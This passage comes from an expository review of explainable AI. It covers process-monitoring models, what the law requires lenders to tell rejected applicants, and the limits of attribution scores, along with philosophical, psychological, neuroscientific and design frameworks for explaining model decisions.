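The project also let people correct the models, for example by dismissing false alarms or relabelling images. Inspectors suggested that a strange heat map could reveal images the model had handled incorrectly, which developers could then add to the training data. But operators may label similar situations differently, and retraining a complex model can take hours or days. Operators often don't distinguish between the model and the explainer, so a bad explanation may make them distrust a good prediction. The guidebook therefore recommends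 evaluating the model and the explainer separately.

### Predicting how a business case will unfold

In predictive process monitoring, "process" means a business workflow, such as handling a loan application or an insurance claim. The models forecast how an unfinished case will continue. They learn from an event log, which records each activity in a case, its start and end times, and often the employee responsible.

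*Interpretable and explainable machine learning methods for predictive process monitoring* (Mehdiyev, Majlatow and Fettke, 2025) gives the example of a metal part. Workers welded it on 18 April 2019, then ground, pressed and shaped it. An X-ray examination ended on 25 April at 10:26, and the last step, smoothing the edges, ended the next day at 17:50. From the first five steps, a model could predict the next activity (smoothing), the remaining time (about 31 hours) or an outcome, such as whether the part will pass inspection.

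The review covers 107 studies. Finance appeared in 55 of them, healthcare in 31, customer support in 25 and manufacturing in 16.

| What the models predicted | Studies (of 107) |
|---|---|
| Outcome of the case | 65 |
| Next event | 30 |
| Time, such as time remaining | 23 |
| Other measures, such as cost | 15 |

Readable models appeared in 64 studies and black-box models in 59, so at least 16 studies used both. Decision trees were the most common readable type, used in 22 studies. Among the black-box studies, 38 used deep learning, 26 used gradient boosting (which combines many small models trained one after another) and 16 used random forests.

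These counts make readable models look more popular than they are, because Mehdiyev and colleagues left out studies that used a black-box model without explaining it. Studies that used a readable model didn't need a separate explanation to be included.

Researchers explained the black-box models with general methods such as SHAP, LIME and counterfactuals, and some designed methods for event logs. One of these, XNAP, passes relevance backwards through a network's layers to show which earlier events affected its prediction of the next one. DiCE4EL adapts a general method for finding counterfactuals. In another study, researchers used explanations to decide how to retrain a random forest and improved its performance. This is evidence that the explanations helped developers, though not necessarily the employees who handle the cases.

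Many of the studies use the same few public datasets. At least one event log from the annual Business Process Intelligence Challenge appears in 61 of them, and 26 use its 2012 log of loan applications at a Dutch bank. Shared data make methods easier to compare, but fewer than half of the studies tested their approach on more than one dataset, so it is uncertain how well the methods would work in other organisations.

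### What lenders must tell applicants

A model of the loan workflow might predict that an application will take another week. A credit-scoring model predicts whether the applicant will repay. In many countries, the law entitles rejected applicants to some explanation.

In the United States, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitle a rejected applicant to an adverse action notice that gives the specific, principal reasons for the decision. A valid reason might be that credit-card balances were too high compared with their limits. Saying only that the applicant failed to reach the required score isn't enough. The official commentary on the rules says that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help. The reasons must be factors that the lender scored, but the lender need not explain how or why they counted against the applicant.

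The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain fully automated decisions. Lawyers long disagreed about whether this was a right to an explanation, because the clearest statement of such a right is in a non-binding part of the text. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice settled much of the dispute in a case about a credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that people can demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach their result. Providing a complex formula is not enough, but explaining how different personal data would have changed the result may be.

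Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. The right applies to certain high-risk uses, including most credit scoring, when a decision significantly affects someone. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. Unlike the GDPR's rule, it also covers decisions that people make with the help of AI.

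Article 86 applies from 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. But the EU's Digital Omnibus amendments postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as credit scoring to 2 December 2027, so the right may have little practical effect for loan applicants before then.

Some legal scholars doubt that such rights help much. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argue that people harmed by an automated decision usually want someone to put it right, not to explain it.

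### Do attribution scores meet these duties?

Attribution scores seem to suit US notices because a lender can rank the factors that lowered an applicant's score and report the first few, but the ranking depends on the baseline. The official commentary describes two acceptable comparisons, with applicants who barely passed or with all applicants. The table shows an invented credit score that adds points for three factors and requires 64 to pass.

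| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who barely passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 24 | 35 |
| Existing debt | 15 | 25 | 22 |
| Length of credit history | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Total | 45 | 65 | 70 |

Compared with applicants who barely passed, the applicant lost the most points on debt (10) and the fewest on income (4). Compared with all applicants, they lost the most on income (15). Both answers are correct and legally acceptable, but they would give the applicant different ideas about what went wrong. For an additive score like this one, SHAP would produce the same differences with a minus sign, so the lender can read the reasons directly from the model.

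Notices can go wrong in more ways when the model is a black box. A notice based on conditional Shapley values could list a variable that the model never used. A notice based on interventional values avoids this error but could leave out a principal reason. In an example by Létoffé and colleagues, the variable that determined the output had a Shapley value of 0.

Attribution scores also don't reliably show how to change the result. If a lender rejects anyone with high debts or a short credit history, the decision works like the OR model, and an applicant with both problems could pay off the debts and still not get the loan. A counterfactual would show that both have to change. It also fits the European court's ruling better, since it describes how different data would have led to a different result.

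An explanation of the model alone would not fully meet Article 86. If a bank employee makes the final decision, the applicant is entitled to know what role the AI system played in it. The bank would have to explain how the employee used the score, which is a part of the bank's workflow that lies outside the model's computation.

### What finance researchers have studied

*Explainable artificial intelligence in finance* (2026) reviewed 90 peer-reviewed articles, using software to map which terms occur together and group texts with similar meanings. The main themes included credit risk, financial forecasting and the use of environmental and social factors in investment. SHAP and LIME formed a separate topic. Interest in explainable AI had grown as regulators put more pressure on financial firms. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Mohsin and Nasim, 2025) found that finance research relies heavily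 on post-hoc methods.

These reviews describe what researchers study but don't establish whether the explanations are faithful or would satisfy a court. The 2026 review, *Opening the Black Box of Financial AI*, cites as its motive that models can become harder to understand as they improve. But credit data usually consist of tables with meaningful columns, and Rudin recommends readable models for such data. The Utrecht loan experiment tested people who judged applications, not applicants trying to understand a rejection.

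### How much of the computation each field explains

Most of these explanations describe how a model's output depends on its inputs or help people judge the output, but they don't show the steps the model takes to produce it.

| Field | What its explanations describe | What domain knowledge added |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine (Doctor XAI) | How the output changes with the patient's history | Which diagnoses belong together |
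| Weather forecasting (ECMWF's checks) | Whether the output is realistic and survives missing data | How real storms behave, and which observations might fail |
| Process industries (EXPLAIN) | Which inputs mattered, and similar past cases | Where sensors are, and how staff solved earlier faults |
| Business workflows | The computation if the model is readable, otherwise mostly its dependence on inputs | What counts as an event, a case and an outcome |
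| Lending | The computation if the score is additive, otherwise mostly its dependence on inputs | Which reasons the law accepts |

People can see the whole computation only in the readable models. XNAP and concept relevance propagation use a network's internal values, but they show only how much relevance passed through its parts.

Domain knowledge made explanations match the model more closely in one measured case, where the ICD-9 tree raised Doctor XAI's score from 0.80 to 0.90. Elsewhere, it mainly helped people check predictions against what they already knew about storms, machines or past cases. Such checks can reveal a wrong prediction even when nobody knows how the model made it. They are less reliable for catching a model that gets the right answer for a bad reason, because the output looks right.

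## What do philosophy, psychology, neuroscience and design contribute to explanation?

Experimental psychology and neuroscience offer ways to investigate a model's computation. Philosophy, design and research on everyday explanation mostly help people decide what to explain and to whom. The papers that propose the main frameworks give little evidence that using these frameworks leads to better explanations.

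### Philosophy: explanations for a purpose

One fact can have several good explanations. *Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) gives the example of a cheetah that runs at 120 km/h. Its muscles and metabolism explain its speed, but so do the fast prey it hunts and the ancestors it evolved from. The best explanation depends on who is asking and why.

They argue that explaining means telling people something so that they understand, and that understanding means being able to draw the conclusions one needs. Someone who has memorised that hard disks store programs, but can't work out why a computer stopped, does not understand computers. A model is therefore explainable to a particular audience, for a particular purpose, to the extent that someone can give that audience the information it needs to draw the right conclusions.

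Nyrup and Robinson apply this to a model that predicts whether patients with brain injuries will regain consciousness within 12 months. Its predictions were correct for 88% of patients in an external test dataset. The model is a weighted sum of nine input variables taken from brain scans and clinical details, so people can follow its whole computation.

| Purpose | What people need to work out | Is the model explainable? |
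|---|---|---|
| Research on consciousness | How the result fits earlier findings about the brain | To a high degree |
| Deciding whether to use the model at a new hospital | Whether the same correlations hold for that hospital's patients | Only partly |
| Treating a patient | How much weight to give the prediction beside other tests | Only partly |

For the second purpose, doctors would need to know what else affects the brain activity that the model relies on. Depression, antidepressants and childhood poverty all do, and they may be more common at the new hospital. For the third, doctors would need to know whether a blood test and the model detect the same biological process, because two signs of one process are weaker evidence than two independent signs. They could not learn either of these things from a fuller explanation of the model's computation.

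People may also need less explanation than developers expect. Clinicians at a hospital with a model for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, wanted to know what data the model used, how its developers had tested it and which decisions it was meant to support. They did not ask what had caused each case, since the treatment was the same regardless of the cause.

### Comforting but false explanations

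An obvious objection to this definition is that it allows false explanations. Nyrup and Robinson describe an extreme case in which an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma and the relatives ask why. If the explanation's only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness, and they believe in astrology, then an astrological explanation would count as a good one, even though the model did not use astrology.

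Nyrup and Robinson accept this conclusion but reply that such cases are rare. Relatives usually want a story that is also true, and astrology doesn't provide one. Critics can also challenge the purpose itself, since offering relatives only a coherent story would be paternalistic. Nyrup and Robinson would rather people argue openly about purposes than hide the disagreement in a definition of "explanation". They allow that a meaningful story may matter more than accuracy when someone is dying.

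The reply is less reassuring when the person explaining has something to gain. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a carmaker that blames a self-driving car's accident on poor roads or human error and leaves out the car's delayed braking. Everything the company says could be true. An explanatory pragmatist can object that the public wants to know whether the car is safe and so needs to hear about the brakes, but only someone who already knows about the delay can make that objection. The definition clarifies what the public should be told, but independent tests of faithfulness are still needed to check whether they were told it.

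### Psychology: why this rather than that?

*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017) reviews research on how people explain things to one another. One of the main findings is that "why" questions are contrastive. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, even if they don't mention the alternative, which Miller calls the foil.

Suppose a model gives a breast scan points for three possible diagnoses and chooses the one with the most.

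| Finding | Cancer | Cyst | Healthy tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lump | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Irregular edge | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Patient over 60 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 3.5 | 0 |

If a patient asks why the model chose cancer rather than healthy tissue, the main reason is the lump. If a radiologist asks why it chose cancer rather than a cyst, the lump is irrelevant because it adds 3 points to both, and the main reason is the irregular edge. The foil, which is the alternative named in the question, affects the answer much as the baseline affects an attribution, so software that isn't given the foil may explain the wrong contrast.

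Contrastive questions can also be easier to answer. Miller, Howe and Sonenberg (2017) point out in *Beware of Inmates Running the Asylum* that one only needs to know how the two cases differ, not everything that caused the event. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) credits this finding with inspiring much of the work on counterfactual explanations.

Miller also found that people rarely expect a complete list of causes, and that they select a few in a biased way. A radiologist who asked about the cyst would probably be content to hear about the edge without the half point for age. But selection can hide a fault in the model. If the model also gave cancer 1.5 points for a label printed in the corner of the image, a developer who picked the most medical-sounding causes would leave out the one the radiologist most needed to know. Martens and colleagues call this cherry-picking. In their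 example, a bank tells a rejected applicant to earn more, stay in a job longer and borrow less, but hides that the model would have approved a man.

People also find statistical explanations unsatisfying without a cause, so "Most scans like this one turn out to be cancer" is a weak answer even if it is true. This is a problem for models that rely on correlations. Martens and colleagues distinguish "Why did the system deny me credit?" from "Why am I not creditworthy?", and people may take an answer to the first question as an answer to the second.

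These findings help researchers present what they already know about a computation. They come mainly from studies of people explaining things to each other, so users of AI systems may not want exactly the same kind of explanation. In the Utrecht loan experiment, only counterfactuals significantly improved decisions, but the experiment isn't useful support because its figures don't fit its design.

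### Experiments on models

Psychologists cannot directly observe the steps in someone's thinking, so they vary what people see and infer the steps from the responses. In *Artificial cognition*, Taylor and Taylor (2020) propose that experimental psychology can also help to explain black-box models.

For example, researchers could edit a scan to make four versions, one with both the lump and the label in the corner, one with only the lump, one with only the label, and one with neither. Suppose a neural network gives a cancer probability of 90% with both, 50% with either alone and 10% with neither. The label then affects the prediction as much as the lump does, since each adds 40 percentage points whether or not the other is present.

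A careful experimenter would also add a control, because erasing the label leaves a blank patch that might itself affect the output. If blanking out an equally large area of background changes nothing, the label is more likely to be the cause. LIME and deletion tests also alter inputs, but they don't usually include controls designed to rule out a particular alternative explanation.

This approach can reveal more about the computation than a single set of scores, because researchers can design each experiment to distinguish between two hypotheses. But it only shows how outputs depend on inputs. Experiments with other sums might have shown that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add by the schoolbook method, but only if its own method sometimes gave a different answer from the schoolbook one.

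Hsiao (2026) argues in *Comparability between AI and human cognition and its role in psychological research* that both experimental and computational methods can reveal the mechanisms behind an AI system's behaviour. Different systems may need different methods, so Hsiao wants psychologists and AI researchers to work together to develop methods for particular tasks.

### Neuroscience: the decision stack

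Neuroscientists have identified groups of neurons that take part in a single memory. In mice, they can switch off such a group to make the animal lose the memory, then switch it back on to restore the memory. Khan and colleagues want to explain AI decisions in the same way. Their 2022 framework treats a decision as the product of levels, with simple parts at the bottom and behaviour at the top.

| Level | Brain | Ordinary computer | AI system |
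|---|---|---|---|
| Top | The person's behaviour | Source code | A decision engine that produces the final output |
| Middle | Brain regions and their connections | Machine code | Data stores |
| Bottom | Groups of neurons | Transistors | Nodes, such as artificial neurons |

The bottom level is meant to explain which nodes a decision depended on, and the top level shows what the system decided. The middle level supplies data to both, but Khan and colleagues do not describe what an explanation at that level would look like. They want to consider the whole stack because a failure can start at any level. A wrong diagnosis, for instance, could come from the network or from a faulty patient record.

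They propose this test:

1. Record the activity of every node while the system makes a decision.
2. Mark the nodes that were active.
3. Switch off those nodes and run the decision again.
4. If the decision is reversed, treat the result as the explanation.

Khan and colleagues did not build the system or try the test on data, leaving both to future research. They expect the method to work with any type of data because brains can, but this is a hope based on an analogy.

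Researchers who trace computations in neural networks already use similar interventions, and their experience suggests that the test is too crude. If 5,000 nodes are active for a scan, switching them all off would probably disrupt almost any decision, so the reversal would reveal little about cancer. Activation patching avoids this by changing only selected activations. If researchers switch off a smaller group, backup routes in the network can hide what that group does.

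The result would also be hard to understand. Khan and colleagues want an objective explanation that does not depend on the user and could serve as evidence in court. But they also define explainable AI as a system that can describe its decision-making in a way an average person understands. A list of 5,000 nodes would not meet that definition until someone worked out what the nodes represent. The framework would therefore expose part of the computation but leave others to make it understandable.

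### Design: matching goals with tests

*A Multidisciplinary Survey and Framework for Design and Evaluation of Explainable AI* (Mohseni, Zarei and Ragan, 2020) reviews 226 papers and finds that machine learning researchers tend to evaluate explanations computationally, while human-computer interaction researchers tend to test them with users. Its framework combines both approaches in three layers.

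| Layer | What the team designs | What the team tests |
|---|---|---|
| Outer | The system's goals, and what to explain | Whether users trust it appropriately and do their task better |
| Middle | The interface | Whether users understand the explanation and find it satisfying |
| Inner | The model and the explanation method | Whether the model is reliable and the explanation is faithful |

Teams design from the outside in but test in the reverse order, checking that an explanation is faithful before testing it with users, because an unfaithful explanation would make the user tests misleading. Like Jacovi and Goldberg, Mohseni and colleagues would not rely on human ratings to test faithfulness. For user tests, they suggest a comparison with placebo explanations, which contain no information, such as "The system flagged this scan because its analysis indicated a risk."

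They illustrate the framework with a year-long project in which eight researchers built an assistant that detects fake news. By studying how users thought the system worked, the team discovered that the training data contained unequal numbers of true and fake stories. This imbalance had made the model more confident about the fake ones. The team also hid words with low attribution scores because users found them distracting, and this made the explanations clearer but less complete.

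### Asking the people involved

Designers can start from what people want instead of a list of goals. *Towards a Framework for Interdisciplinary Studies in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Ziethmann, Stieler and colleagues, 2024) introduces the SocioTechXAI Integration Framework, which has three steps. The first is to chart nine possible goals for an explanation, such as safety, learning and acceptance, and three groups of people: those who build a model, those who use it or are affected by it, and those who check or regulate it. The second is to analyze the relevant law, and the third is to hold two focus groups, one with builders and one with users.

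The team tried it on a device that records the heart's electrical activity and uses AI to diagnose problems. Medical staff and AI developers discussed three versions in separate groups. The first gave only a diagnosis. The second added a probability and coloured the parts of the trace that had influenced the diagnosis. The third added five other traces with the same diagnosis, a second colour for parts that counted against it, and bar charts.

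Medical staff wanted to know how the AI had reached its diagnosis and what data its developers had trained it on. They thought the extra material in the third version was mostly unnecessary in an emergency but useful for training. The developers lacked the medical knowledge to see why the five other traces were similar.

Neither group said much about bias, although the team found that the EU's AI Act mentions it often. Asking users what they want can therefore miss a problem that the law addresses or an outside expert would raise. The study included no patients, and the team did not build or test a new explanation based on its findings.

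### Who, what and how

Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, divide the design of an explanation into three questions:

- Who is it for? The framework distinguishes developers, operators such as doctors, validators such as auditors, and subjects such as patients.
- What should it explain? The choice is between one prediction and the whole model, and between the model's behaviour and its internal steps. It also depends on access to the model and on cost.
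- How should people receive it? The options are numbers, pictures, text and interactive tools.

After each answer, designers consider whom they have left out. Dhar and colleagues use the example of an imaginary model that predicts whether heart patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The explanation is for a clinician, so they choose a bar chart of SHAP scores with a sentence underneath. They note that this choice offers nothing to the patient, and that a score for earlier hospital stays could hide the effects of poverty.

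The example also shows, apparently by accident, how putting faithful scores into words can introduce errors. The three highest scores are for a recent emergency admission, low sodium and high blood pressure. The sentence gives the first two as main reasons but replaces high blood pressure with "multiple prior readmissions", so a clinician who read only the sentence would get the third reason wrong.

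### Explanations in successive levels

Miller describes explanation as part of a conversation in which people can ask follow-up questions. *Explanation as a process* (Finzel, Tafler and colleagues, 2021) presents a small system that works this way. Given 16 examples and facts about animals and plants, the system learned two rules for when one living thing would "track down" another. Carnivores track down herbivores, and herbivores track down plants.

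Users can ask for three levels of explanation. A global explanation gives the rules. A local explanation applies them to one case. For example, Bobby the rabbit tracks down a dandelion because Bobby is a herbivore and the dandelion is a plant. Users can then drill down by asking why Bobby is a herbivore, and continue until they reach a basic fact. At that point, they can ask for a picture.

The explanations match the computation because the software takes each answer from the logical proof that produced the classification. A neural network has no such proof, so although a similar dialogue about a cancer scan could start with a heat map and continue with internal features, each level would need its own test of faithfulness. Without these tests, users who asked for more detail might get a longer explanation that is plausible but doesn't match the computation.

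### One flagged scan, two frameworks

Suppose a hospital has a neural network that flags breast scans as cancer, and the network relies partly on the label in the corner of the scan. The hospital also has software that draws a heat map around any lump, regardless of which parts of the scan the network used.

A team using the who, what and how questions would start with the audience. A radiologist needs a quick explanation of one scan, so a heat map with a short sentence seems suitable. The patient needs plain language, and perhaps a statement of what would have changed the result. An auditor needs to know how the network behaves across many scans, so the team would probably end up with several explanations.

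A team using the framework by Mohseni and colleagues would start with a goal, such as helping radiologists recognise false alarms. That goal suggests explaining why the network predicted cancer rather than a cyst. Before showing anyone the heat map, the team would check its faithfulness, perhaps with the weight randomisation test, which the map would fail. The team would then need a better method before testing whether radiologists understood the explanation and made better decisions with it than with a placebo explanation.

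The first team could easily put the bad heat map into use. Dhar and colleagues say that developers should always evaluate their methods, but none of the three questions requires a test. The second team would be more likely to catch the fault, but it could follow all the guidelines for radiologists without explaining anything to the patient. A hospital could use both frameworks, since their advice differs but doesn't conflict.

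### Do the frameworks lead to better explanations?

None of the papers compares explanations that people designed with its framework to explanations they designed without it.

| Proposal | How its authors tried it out |
|---|---|
| Explanatory pragmatism | They analysed a published model on paper |
| Decision stack | They did not try it |
| Mohseni and colleagues' three layers | They built a fake-news assistant and ran user studies |
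| SocioTechXAI Integration Framework | They analysed a law and held two focus groups |
| Who, what and how | They worked through an imaginary hospital case |
| Successive levels of explanation | They built a demonstration about animals and plants |

The fake-news project is the strongest case because the team revised a working system after testing it. But a competent team might have found the same problems without the framework. Finzel and colleagues cite early research in which people made better decisions when they had both pictures and words. This supports combining formats, but it isn't evidence for letting users ask for successive levels of explanation. When they published, Finzel and colleagues had planned their own user study but not yet run it.

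To test a framework properly, researchers would need to have several teams explain the same model, some with the framework and some without, and then compare the decisions users make with those explanations. One pair of teams would not be enough, because any difference might come from one team being more skilled. The gains could be small, since Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation, although that analysis did not compare ways of designing them.
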